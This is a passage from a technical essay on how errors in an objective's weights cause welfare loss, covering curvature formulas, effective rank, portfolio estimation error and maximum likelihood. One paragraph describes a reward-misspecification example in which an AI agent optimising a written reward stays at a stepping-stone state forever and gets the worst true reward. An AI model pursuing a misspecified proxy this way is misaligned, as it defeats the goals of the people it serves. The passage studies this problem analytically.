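In a linear objective, such as a fixed value for each hour with no rising costs, H is zero. The shape of the feasible set may still keep the loss second-order. Yang and Yuan show that if the feasible set has a smoothly curved boundary, the curvature of that boundary takes over the role of H. They estimate the true weights μ from n observations with covariance Σ, and for large n the expected loss is approximately

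(1/(2n‖μ‖)) × the sum over boundary directions of (error variance)/(boundary curvature)

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. Errors perpendicular to the boundary drop out, because they leave the optimum where it is to first order.

One example is an ellipse whose length is L times its width. If the true weights point along the long axis, the optimum is at the sharply curved tip, and the expected loss is proportional to 1/L. If they point along the short axis, the optimum is on the flat side, where the same formula gives an expected loss proportional to L². For an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, equal error variances cause a thousand times as much expected loss on the side as at the tip.

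If the feasible set has straight edges and corners, there is no curvature to invert. The best choice is normally a corner, and a small weight error either leaves the choice unchanged or moves it to another corner. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves that the average loss over many such problems is still quadratic if the true weights vary smoothly from one problem to the next. An error of size ε can change the decision only if the true weights are within about ε of a tie between two corners. The share of problems this close to a tie is proportional to ε, and so is the loss from each wrong switch, so the average loss is proportional to ε².

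Their formula replaces H⁻¹ with a sum over all the boundaries at which two corners tie. A boundary contributes more if many problems lie close to it, if the two corners are far apart and if the errors tend to point across it. For a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues found that the average loss grew as a power of the error's size, with measured exponents between 1.98 and 2.016. This average is of little use to someone with a single objective, because the error either causes no loss or moves the solution to another corner.

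*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that such a jump can be disastrous, using the example of an AI agent that moves between three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward. From there it can reach a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and then a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state for a long time. The best policy is to keep going for the goal. But the written objective gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20, because people value it as a means to the goal. If M is large and the wait in the common state is long enough, the agent does better on the written objective by staying at the stepping stone forever, which gives it a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible.

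This error is in the weights, because the average reward is a weighted sum of the shares of time spent in each state. The agent can spend only a small share of its time at the goal, so the possible combinations of shares form a very flat triangle. A small change in the relative weights is enough to move the optimum from the best corner to the worst.

### Classifying a real objective

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth distinguishes several ways a simplified objective, or proxy, can differ from what people value. A subset proxy omits some features that matter, as when a university department counts publications and ignores their significance. A wrongly weighted proxy includes every feature but gets their importance wrong, for example by using x + y because nobody knows the weights in αx + βy. A correlated proxy measures something else that usually moves with what people value.

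The inverse-curvature formula is suited to wrongly weighted proxies. One of Neth's examples shows how much the weights can matter. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with neither below zero, and suppose limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the true value is x + y, the best outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which loses about 2.4 in true value.

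Suppose instead that the true weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and the proxy weights both features equally. The loss is only 0.014, and the formula, applied along the curved limit, predicts it almost exactly. If the omission of beauty is also treated as a weight error, equal to the feature's full weight of 1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.36, but the actual loss is 2.4. The prediction is too low because the optimiser moves far from x*.

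The welfare loss defined here is what Neth calls "ideal proxy loss", the shortfall from the best attainable value. "Actual proxy loss" compares the outcome with the starting point. Maximising happiness alone makes things worse for someone who starts with 3 of each feature, but slightly better for someone who starts with 2 of each. An outcome can therefore improve on the status quo and still have a large welfare loss.

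*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies nine faulty reward functions in a similar way. A misweighted reward includes the right considerations, such as commuting time and acceleration in a traffic system, but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the reward uses different considerations to capture the same concept, much as a correlated proxy does. In an error of scope, the reward measures the right thing in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

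A specification with an error of scope can easily look accurate, since the city may have measured highway speeds precisely and weighted them correctly. One check is to imagine a single feature getting much worse while everything else stays the same. If the score does not change, the objective omits that feature, and more precise weights on the other features will not correct the omission. If the score changes by the wrong amount, the error is in a weight or in the curvature. If it changes correctly but peaks in the wrong place, the error is in the target.

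Wrong weights sometimes matter very little. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* describes a "flat maximum effect" in prediction, where equal weights often do nearly as well as optimised ones. The correlation between an equally weighted score and any other score with non-negative weights is at least the smallest row average of the features' correlation matrix. For five features that all correlate at 0.8 with one another, this lower bound is 0.84. The argument depends on the features continuing to move together. Officers who can extend the library's opening hours without changing the bus service can choose combinations that never occurred in the data, and then the weights can matter a great deal.

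## How the loss grows with the number of specified dimensions

A bakery sells d kinds of bread and decides how many loaves of each to bake. If its profit on rye does not depend on how many baguettes it bakes, H is diagonal and the trace formula becomes a plain sum:

expected loss ≈ ½(h₁σ₁² + h₂σ₂² + … + h_dσ_d²)

If every product h_iσ_i² is at least some positive number c, the sum is at least cd, so the expected loss is at least cd/2. If every product is also at most C, the expected loss is at most Cd/2. The loss then grows in proportion to d, so doubling the range of breads roughly doubles the loss.

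Correlations between the errors do not affect this sum, since H is diagonal. The bound also holds for any H if the errors are uncorrelated, with h_i as the diagonal entries. When neither matrix is diagonal, a new dimension can reduce the loss, as the second forecast error did in Theil's example. But if every eigenvalue of H is at least some positive h, the trace is at least h times the sum of the variances, whatever the correlations. This lower bound rises with each added variance, which limits how far new dimensions can reduce the loss.

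c has to stay the same as the number of specified dimensions grows. People often specify the most important dimensions first, so later ones may contribute less to the loss. If these contributions shrink fast enough, the total loss stays bounded.

A shorter specification can be worse, even though the expected loss grows linearly with the number of specified dimensions. A bakery that sets no number for rye will still bake some, perhaps as much as last year. If that amount is m away from the best one, the loss from leaving rye out of the plan is ½hm², while the expected loss from specifying it with a typical error of σ is ½hσ². Specifying rye is therefore better whenever σ is smaller than m.

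### Absolute loss and the share of value lost

Whether a growing loss matters depends on whether the total value grows too. A bakery with a hundred kinds of bread has more profit to lose than one with ten, because each kind brings in its own profit. A manufacturer can keep adding settings to the recipe for a single loaf, such as flour, water, salt, proving time and oven temperature, but the loaf is worth about the same however many settings there are.

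In the table, h = 1 and σ = 0.1 in every dimension. Each dimension adds 1 unit of value in the third column, and the total value is fixed at 10 in the last two columns.

| Dimensions | Expected loss (formula) | Share lost, value grows with d | Share lost, value fixed (formula) | Share lost, value fixed (bell-shaped welfare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 4.9% |
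| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 500% | 99% |

The bakery with many breads always loses half a per cent. For the single loaf, the formula eventually gives a loss of five times the loaf's whole value, which is impossible if the worst loaf is worth nothing. The last column shows the exact loss for one welfare function that never falls below zero,

W = 10 × exp(−(e₁² + … + e_d²)/20)

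with normal errors. Its curvature at the peak is 1 in every direction, so the formula cannot distinguish it from a quadratic. But each wrong setting multiplies the loaf's value by a factor slightly below one, and the value approaches zero without crossing it.

The formula fails here even though no single error has grown. The length of the whole displacement is about σ√d, which is 0.3 with ten settings and 10 with ten thousand, and an expansion around x* is unreliable that far away. The many-bread bakery does not have this problem. Its welfare is a sum of separate functions, one for each bread, so the approximation works for the total if it works for each bread. An analyst with a long specification should therefore check whether the value of getting one item right depends on the others being right.

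### When the measurements have to be shared out

So far the errors have stayed the same size as the list has grown. That is optimistic if someone has to find out what the right numbers are and has limited time to do it. Suppose the manufacturer can afford N test bakes, and each one measures the best value of a single setting with error variance s². Split equally, they give N/d tests per setting. The average of those tests has variance

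σ_i² = s²/(N/d) = ds²/N

and adding up the d contributions gives

expected loss ≈ ½ · d · h · (ds²/N) = ½hs²d²/N

The loss now grows with the square of d. Twice as many settings means twice as many places to go wrong, each with twice the error variance. With h = 1, s = 1 and 1,000 tests:

| Settings | Tests per setting | Standard deviation of each error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
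| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

The manufacturer must increase the number of tests in proportion to d to hold the loss per setting constant, and in proportion to d² to hold the total loss constant. Splitting the tests unequally can lower the total loss when some settings are steeper or harder to measure than others, but not when they are all alike.

In a real test bake, the baker would probably try a whole recipe and record how good the bread was, rather than measure one setting at a time. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, analyses this kind of search, in which someone can pick any outcome and observe its value with some noise. For quadratic functions with their optimum well inside a fixed region, the lowest worst-case expected loss that any method can achieve after N trials is of order d²/N.

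Shamir's method changes every coordinate at once, each randomly up or down by the same small amount, and uses the resulting score to estimate all the slopes. The estimate is right on average, but it derives d slopes from a single score, and the bound on its mean square grows with d². Some kinds of noise allow a better rate, as good as d/N. If every trial revealed the slopes directly, the loss would fall like 1/N with no explicit dependence on d.

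If the manufacturer sells the test loaves, it cares about their average quality as well as the final recipe. Shamir proves that the average loss over the trials is of order d/√N, even for quadratic functions. Ignoring constants, with 10 settings and 10,000 trials the average loss is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the final recipe.

### An exact case from investment

Sometimes one measurement covers every dimension, so adding dimensions does not reduce the data for each one. For example, each month of stock-market history gives one return for every asset. Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, calculate the expected loss for an investor who relies on such a history.

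The investor divides money between d risky assets and a riskless one. Holding amounts w of the risky assets gives a utility of

wᵀμ − (γ/2)wᵀVw

where μ is the list of expected returns above the riskless rate, V is the covariance matrix of returns and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose first that the investor knows V but estimates μ by averaging the returns over T months. An error in μ is a weight error, since μ is the marginal value of each holding before any penalty for risk. The average of T independent months has covariance V/T, and the curvature matrix H is γV. The weight-error formula gives

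expected loss = ½ tr(H⁻¹Σ_g) = ½ tr((γV)⁻¹V/T) = d/(2γT)

because V⁻¹V is the identity matrix, whose trace is d. Kan and Zhou write N for the number of assets, so their version is N/(2γT). The result is exact because the utility function is quadratic.

The covariance matrix has dropped out, even though an investor who chooses between similar assets can get the weights badly wrong. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give the example of two assets that both have an expected return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent a year, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent instead, the optimiser puts 635 per cent of the money into it and −535 per cent into the other. Exchanging one asset for the other hardly changes the risk, so the objective is very flat in this direction, and a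 small error in the estimated return shifts the weights a long way.

But it is also easier to estimate the difference between two such similar assets. Their returns typically differ by only 2.8 percentage points in a year, so eight years of data reduce the typical error in the difference to one point. Flatter directions amplify errors more, but the errors in them tend to be smaller. The two effects cancel, so every direction contributes 1/(2γT) to the expected loss. Stock returns tend to rise and fall together, which gives V a low effective rank, but this does not reduce the loss.

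#### When it is better not to invest

If the investor knew μ, the best portfolio would have a utility of θ²/(2γ), where θ is its Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation. Subtracting the expected loss leaves

(θ² − d/T)/(2γ)

Holding only the riskless asset gives a utility of zero. As Kan and Zhou point out, the investor therefore does better to hold no risky assets when θ² is less than d/T.

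With ten assets, ten years of monthly data, γ = 3 and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the best portfolio is worth 0.67 per cent a month, but the expected loss is 1.39 per cent. On average, the investor ends up 0.72 per cent a month worse off than by doing nothing, and would need 250 months of data to break even.

#### Estimating the covariance matrix as well

In practice the investor has to estimate V too. Kan and Zhou calculate the loss as a percentage of the best attainable utility, assuming normally distributed returns. With 120 months of data and a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the figures are:

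| Assets | Only means estimated | Only covariances estimated | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 2% | 24% |
| 5 | 104% | 6% | 130% |
| 10 | 208% | 14% | 298% |
| 25 | 521% | 56% | 1,168% |

A loss above 100 per cent means that not investing would have been better. The first column of losses rises in proportion to the number of assets. The last column rises about twice as much, and with 25 assets it is about twice the sum of the two separate losses.

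The extra loss arises because the two errors interact. On average, the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix is too large by a factor of T/(T − d − 2). With 25 assets and 120 months, this makes the investor's positions 29 per cent too large on average, which increases the loss from any error in the means. Underestimating the curvature had the same effect on a weight error in one dimension. As the number of assets approaches the number of months, the loss grows without limit, so this investor's loss grows linearly only while d is small compared with T.

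Kan and Zhou find that errors in the covariances are unimportant next to errors in the means when d/T is small. But with 25 assets, 60 months of data and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, errors in the covariances alone reduce utility by 337 per cent of its best value, compared with 260 per cent for errors in the means alone. Many finance researchers had previously treated the covariance errors as unimportant by comparison.

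#### Whether another asset is worth adding

The table keeps the Sharpe ratio fixed as the number of assets grows, which makes additional assets look worse than they are. A new asset gives the investor more choice and usually raises θ. If the covariances are known, the expression θ² − d/T implies that adding an asset is worthwhile only if it raises θ² by more than 1/T.

Kan and Zhou compare ten assets whose best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 with 25 assets whose best portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3. If the covariances are known, the larger set is better only when the investor has more than 300 months of data. With less data, the added loss from estimation error exceeds the gain from the 15 additional assets.

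Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, apply this trade-off by first choosing the number of assets that maximises expected utility after accounting for estimation error, and then optimising the holdings. On historical data, these portfolios outperformed the same strategies applied to every available asset.

### How much data an optimiser needs

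An investor who distrusts estimates can put the same amount into every asset, a strategy known as the 1/N rule. It needs no data, so its loss comes only from the gap between an equal split and the best portfolio. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 optimising strategies against this rule on seven sets of market data and found that none was consistently better. They estimate that an investor in the US stock market would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data before optimising 25 assets beat the equal split, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

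These figures follow almost directly from the linear formula. Let θ₀ be the Sharpe ratio of the equal split. If the investor puts the right total amount into it, the loss is (θ² − θ₀²)/(2γ). Optimising with known covariances loses d/(2γT), so it is better only when

T > d/(θ² − θ₀²)

The 2006 draft sets θ at 0.15 and θ₀ at 0.12. The difference of their squares is 0.0081, which gives about 3,090 months of data for 25 assets and 6,170 for 50. The data needed is proportional to the number of assets if the Sharpe ratios stay the same.

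The required number of months also depends heavily on how good the equal split is. If θ₀ is 0.08 instead of 0.12, the requirement for 25 assets falls to a little over 1,600 months. If θ is 0.4 and θ₀ is 0.2, it is just over 200 months. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 months therefore applies to a market in which the equal split is already close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why this might be the case. If a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away, the equal split becomes optimal as the number of assets grows.

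The historical comparisons are consistent with the direction of the effect in the formula. In the one data set with only three assets, several of the optimising strategies earned a higher risk-adjusted return than the equal split, although the differences were not statistically significant. An investor can also combine the two approaches. In a simulation with 25 assets and 120 months, Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, found that combining the plain optimiser with the equal split raised utility from −81 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

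### How far the loss strays from its average

The writer of an objective makes only one set of errors, so the actual loss may not be close to the expected loss. The two can be very different when there are few dimensions, but when there are many, higher-than-expected losses on some dimensions tend to offset lower-than-expected losses on others.

Suppose the errors are normal and independent, with the same variance and curvature in every dimension. The loss is then ½h(e₁² + … + e_d²). Each squared error has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the loss has a mean of ½hσ²d and a standard deviation of hσ²√(d/2). Dividing one by the other gives

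standard deviation of loss / mean loss = √(2/d)

With h = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before:

| Dimensions | Mean loss | Standard deviation / mean | Middle 95% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.41 | 0.000005 to 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.016 to 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.045 | 4.6 to 5.4 |

Someone who specifies one number may well lose almost nothing, or may lose five times the average, but someone who specifies a thousand will almost certainly lose close to the average.

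For similar reasons, it is hard to improve a good outcome by accident. If a recipe is at a distance of 1 from the best one, with h = 1, and every setting changes at random by about 0.1, the loss changes by uᵀe + ½eᵀe, where u is the original displacement and e is the vector of random changes. The first term is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and its standard deviation is 0.1 for any number of settings. The second term always raises the loss, by an average of 0.005d for d settings. With one setting, nearly half of all random changes improve the recipe, and with ten, about three in ten do. With a hundred, the second term averages 0.5, and almost every change makes the bread worse.

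This regularity depends on many directions contributing similar amounts. In general, if λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of HΣ, the number that replaces d in √(2/d) is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

which is one way to measure the effective dimension. It equals d when all the eigenvalues are the same. If a single direction accounts for half the expected loss, it is never more than 4, however many other directions share the rest. The standard deviation is then always at least 71 per cent of the mean.

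Errors with a common source have a similar effect. If all the curvatures are equal and each error has a correlation of 0.5 with every other, the mean loss is the same as for independent errors. But with a hundred dimensions, the standard deviation of the loss is 72 per cent of the mean instead of 14 per cent, and adding more dimensions hardly reduces that percentage. A manufacturer whose thermometers and scales all came from the same careless supplier can therefore have a loss far below or far above the mean, even with a long recipe.

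Investors face this problem when they estimate the covariance matrix. *A Robust Approach to Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* (Lassance, Martín-Utrera and Simaan, 2021) calculates how much the utility of an optimised portfolio varies with the sample of returns the investor has. For 25 assets, 120 months of data and γ = 3, the two-standard-deviation range around the mean is −12.4 per cent to 0.94 per cent, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 per cent. If the investor knew the covariances and had to estimate only the means, the standard deviation would be just under 1 per cent. A mistake in the covariance matrix can make many positions too large at once, so it does not average out across assets the way independent errors do.

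## When low effective rank keeps the loss bounded

The expected loss for the single loaf grew in proportion to the number of settings because the curvature was the same for every setting. In a real recipe, the amounts of flour and water matter far more than the hundredth item on the list. If the curvature falls quickly enough from one setting to the next, further settings add almost nothing to the expected loss.

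### The bound and its three factors

Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of H and v₁, …, v_d the corresponding eigenvectors, each of length 1. The variance of the displacement along v_i is v_iᵀΣv_i, so

tr(HΣ) = h₁(v₁ᵀΣv₁) + … + h_d(v_dᵀΣv_d)

No direction has a variance above λ_max(Σ), the largest eigenvalue of Σ. Putting that value in place of every variance can only raise the sum, which gives tr(HΣ) ≤ λ_max(Σ) tr(H). By the definition of effective rank, tr(H) = λ_max(H) r(H), and therefore

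expected loss ≤ ½ λ_max(Σ) λ_max(H) r(H)

The number of dimensions, d, does not appear in the bound, so the loss stays bounded as d grows if all three factors do. The two sides are equal when the errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, because the variance in every direction is then λ_max(Σ). Exchanging H and Σ in the argument gives a second bound, with r(Σ) in place of r(H).

A low effective rank does not by itself keep the loss bounded if λ_max(Σ) grows. Suppose the i-th setting in the recipe has curvature 1/i², so that r(H) never exceeds about 1.6. The manufacturer again splits 1,000 test bakes equally among the settings, and each test has an error variance of 1. With ten settings, each averaged error has a variance of 0.01 and the expected loss is 0.0077. With 1,000 settings, the variance is 1 and the expected loss is 0.82, about a hundred times as much.

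Correlated errors can also raise λ_max(Σ). If 1,000 errors each have a variance of 0.01 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the direction where all the errors are equal is about 5. The bound for the recipe is then 4.1. The actual loss is still 0.0082, because H is diagonal and the correlations therefore don't affect it. But if H were steepest in that direction, with an eigenvalue of 1, that direction alone would add 2.5 to the loss.

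### How quickly the curvature has to fall

In the table, the i-th eigenvalue of H is i^(−α), so the eigenvalues fall faster when α is larger. The errors are uncorrelated, each with variance 0.01. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, so the expected loss is exactly 0.005 × r(H).

| α | r(H) at d = 1,000 | Loss at d = 10 | Loss at d = 1,000 | Loss at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 5,000 |
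| 0.5 | 62 | 0.025 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.015 | 0.037 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.0077 | 0.0082 | 0.0082 |

The loss stays bounded as the list of settings grows only if α is greater than 1. Doubling the list from k settings to 2k adds k eigenvalues, each roughly k^(−α), so r(H) rises by roughly k^(1−α). If α = 1, r(H) rises by about 0.69 with every doubling, and the loss rises by 0.0035 each time, without limit. If α = 0.5, each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the previous one. If α = 2, each adds about half as much as the previous one, and r(H) approaches a ceiling of π²/6, or 1.64.

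With a realistic number of settings, the loss changes gradually as α crosses 1. With 1,000 settings, it is 0.053 for α = 0.9 and 0.028 for α = 1.1. At α = 1, the loss has no upper bound as settings are added, but it does not reach 0.1 until there are about 270 million of them.

### Other quantities with the same name

The exact rank of H is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, however small. The participation ratio, tr(H)²/tr(H²), gives small eigenvalues less weight. It is the same formula that determined how far the loss strays from its average, applied here to H instead of HΣ. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains that if n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, lowering one of the n gives a participation ratio between n − 1 and n, whereas the exact rank stays at n until that eigenvalue reaches zero.

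These measures can differ widely. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of 1 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. Its effective rank is 11, its participation ratio is 110 and its exact rank is 1,000. With uncorrelated errors of variance 0.01, the expected loss is 0.055, which equals the bound computed with the effective rank. The bound would be 0.55 with the participation ratio and 5 with the exact rank. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that the participation ratio lies between the effective rank r and r². Using the participation ratio in the bound is therefore safe but can be very pessimistic.

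Papers use the term "effective rank" for different quantities. *On the sample covariance matrix estimator of reduced effective rank population matrices* (2012) credits the mathematician Roman Vershynin with the definition used here, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the term for the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses it for a measure based on the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is more sensitive to a long tail of small eigenvalues. The usual entropy formula gives 723 in the example. Anyone who takes an effective rank from a paper should check which formula produced it before using it in the bound.

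A few large eigenvalues do not guarantee a low effective rank either. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2015), in *Normal approximation and concentration of spectral projectors of sample covariance*, discuss a standard model with a few strong components plus a constant background. As the dimension d increases, the background eventually dominates the trace, and the effective rank grows in proportion to d. If the recipe above had 100,000 settings, with all but one still at 0.01, its effective rank would be about 1,000 and the loss about 5. An analyst who has found the large eigenvalues still needs to know whether the others fall towards zero or level off above it.

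### When only the total matters

Suppose the manufacturer bakes the same loaf in d ovens and sells everything to one supermarket, which cares only about the total. The loss is half the squared error in the total:

½(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_d)²

Multiplying this out gives every pair of errors the same coefficient, so H has 1 in every entry. Moving loaves from one oven to another doesn't change the loss, so every direction is flat except baking more in every oven. The exact rank and the effective rank are both 1, the lowest possible.

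Yet independent errors with variance σ² still cause an expected loss of dσ²/2, because the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 ovens, the expected loss is 5, the same as for 1,000 equally steep settings. The single steep direction has an eigenvalue of d, so λ_max(H) grows as fast as r(H) does when all settings are equally steep. Gabaix's hundred neglected factors all moved the same choice and combined in this way.

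Effective rank does not measure the scale of H, since multiplying H by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged. If welfare depended on the average output per oven instead of the total, every entry of H would be 1/d² and its effective rank would still be 1. The expected loss would then be σ²/(2d), which is 0.000005 for 1,000 ovens.

The manufacturer could avoid the problem by writing down the total and letting the bakers divide it among the ovens. The objective would then contain one number, and if its error also had a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss would be 0.005. This helps only if the manufacturer can judge the total more accurately than by adding up its separate guesses.

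### When errors are largest where welfare is flat

The bound assumes the worst case for Σ, in which every direction has the largest variance. Errors are often smaller in steep directions than in flat ones. If their variance is inversely proportional to curvature, the flat directions contribute as much to the loss as the steep ones, and a low effective rank of H no longer reduces the loss.

Suppose a weather service forecasts the chance of rain in each of d towns, and welfare is the sum over towns of the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a town where the true chance is p, the curvature at the best forecast is 1/(p(1 − p)). If the service uses the share of rainy days among n independent past days, the variance of its error is p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.5, the curvature is 4 and the variance is 0.25/n. For p = 0.1, the curvature is 11.1 and the variance is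 0.09/n. In both towns the product is 1/n and the loss is 1/(2n), so for all the towns together

expected loss ≈ d/(2n)

The approximation needs enough data. If a town's records included no rain and the service forecast a zero chance of rain, the service's loss would be infinite.

Here Σ = H⁻¹/n, so the trace formula gives ½ tr(HH⁻¹)/n = d/(2n) whatever the eigenvalues of H. H cancels in the same way for Kan and Zhou's investor with known covariances.

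#### Why maximum likelihood produces this pattern

Ostrovskii and Bach (2018), in *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance*, set out the general theory. Someone estimates d parameters by maximising the average log-probability of n observations, and welfare is the same average over all possible observations. At the true parameters the slope of welfare is zero, but the slope of the sample average is not, because the sample is finite. This error in the slope is a weight error with covariance G/n, where G is the covariance of the slope for a single observation. By the rule for weight errors,

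Σ = H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n

If the model is correct, G equals H. With one parameter, let p be the probability of an observation, and let p′ and p″ be its first and second derivatives. The second derivative of ln p is p″/p − (p′/p)², where p′/p is the slope of ln p. Averaging over observations weights each term by p, so the p″/p part becomes the sum of the p″, which is zero because the probabilities add up to one for every value of the parameter. This leaves minus the average squared slope. The curvature H is minus the average second derivative, so it equals G, the variance of the slope, and Σ = H⁻¹/n.

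The data are most informative about the parameters that most affect the model's fit. They provide little information about a parameter that hardly changes the fit, but errors in that parameter also add little to the loss. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) notes that when the model is correct, no other method can improve on d/(2n) in large samples in the worst case over nearby parameter values.

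If the model is wrong, G and H differ and the expected loss becomes

tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n)

Statisticians call tr(H⁻¹G) the effective dimension. It can differ from the number of parameters, d. For example, if someone estimates a single average and assumes the measurements have a variance of 1 when it is really 4, the effective dimension is 4, although there is only one parameter. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, point out that the effective dimension can be much smaller or much larger than d, depending on whether the eigenvalues of G fall faster or more slowly than those of H. According to Liu and Harchaoui (2023), in *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance*, it can even stay bounded as d grows, if the two matrices share eigenvectors and G's eigenvalues fall exponentially while H's follow a power law.

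These are large-sample results. For one class of smooth losses, Ostrovskii and Bach prove that a sample size n on the order of d times the effective dimension is enough. For a correct model with 100 parameters, that is on the order of 10,000 observations.

#### When the data and welfare have different curvatures

The cancellation depends on welfare and the log-probability being the same function. Let F be the curvature of the log-probability and H the curvature of welfare. For a correct model, Σ is F⁻¹/n and the expected loss is tr(HF⁻¹)/(2n). If the data are equally informative in every direction, so that F is the identity matrix, and welfare has curvatures 1/i², the low effective rank of H keeps the loss below about 1.64/(2n) for any number of dimensions. If instead H is the identity matrix and the log-probability has curvatures 1/i², the loss is 385/(2n) with just ten dimensions.

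In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how to learn a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They measure this error with the Hessian of the function used for fitting, so an error counts for little if it hardly affects how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The weight on a feature that barely influenced the expert can therefore stay far from its true value even when the measured error is small. If an AI system later optimised the learned reward in a setting where that feature mattered, the loss could be large.

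#### Noisy optimisation

An imperfect optimiser can produce the same pattern even when the objective is perfectly written. In *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle*, Kuzborskij, Cesa-Bianchi and Szepesvári (2019) analyse a learner that draws its parameters at random with probability density proportional to exp(−γ × loss). This is an idealised model of some noisy training methods, and a larger γ means less noise. Near a smooth optimum, the errors are approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/γ, so they are largest in the directions where the loss is flattest. Each curved direction therefore adds 1/(2γ) to the expected loss, regardless of how curved it is.

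Exactly flat directions contribute nothing, so the relevant count is the exact rank of H. If a direction is flat to second order but the loss grows as e⁴, it contributes 1/(4γ) instead of 1/(2γ). *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes the general result for such "singular" models, in which a smaller geometric quantity can replace the usual coefficient of d/2.

### Measuring displacements in units of typical error

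The effective rank of H changes with the units, as it did when the school kitchen measured potatoes in hundreds of kilograms. If the manufacturer measured the i-th setting of the recipe with curvatures 1/i² in units i times as large, every curvature would be 1, and with 1,000 settings r(H) would rise from 1.6 to 1,000. The standard deviation of the i-th error would fall from 0.1 to 0.1/i, so the expected loss would still be 0.0082. The bound would still hold, but it would rise from 0.0082 to 5.

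A natural choice is to measure displacements relative to the errors people typically make. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and write e = Σ^½u, so that the components of u are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The curvature matrix for u is

S = Σ^½HΣ^½

S has the same eigenvalues as HΣ, so they do not depend on the original units. Its trace is tr(HΣ), which turns the bound into an equality:

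expected loss = ½ λ_max(S) r(S)

The table applies this to 1,000 dimensions. Where the errors have equal variances, the variance is 0.01.

| Case | r(H) | λ_max(S) | r(S) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe with curvatures 1/i² | 1.6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.0082 |
| The same recipe in the larger units | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.0082 |
| Ovens where only the total matters | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum likelihood, curvatures 1/i², n = 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

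For maximum likelihood, S is the identity matrix divided by n, so its effective rank is d. For the ovens, r(S) is as low as r(H), and the problem shows up in λ_max(S). Any report of an effective rank should therefore include the largest eigenvalue.

### How a prior restores the bound

With Σ = H⁻¹/n, the error variance in a very flat direction is very large. For example, with a curvature of 0.0001 and 100 observations, the standard deviation of the error is 10. The person writing the objective may already know that the true value is very unlikely to be that far from a reasonable guess. Bayesian statisticians express such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution describing what someone believes before seeing the data.

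Suppose the prior is normal with a variance of 1/a in each direction, independently. Precision is the reciprocal of variance, so a is the precision of the prior. In a direction with curvature λ_i, the data have a precision of nλ_i. For normal errors the two precisions add, and the variance that remains after combining them is 1/(nλ_i + a). Multiplying by the curvature and halving gives

expected loss = ½ Σ λ_i/(nλ_i + a) = (1/(2n)) Σ nλ_i/(nλ_i + a)

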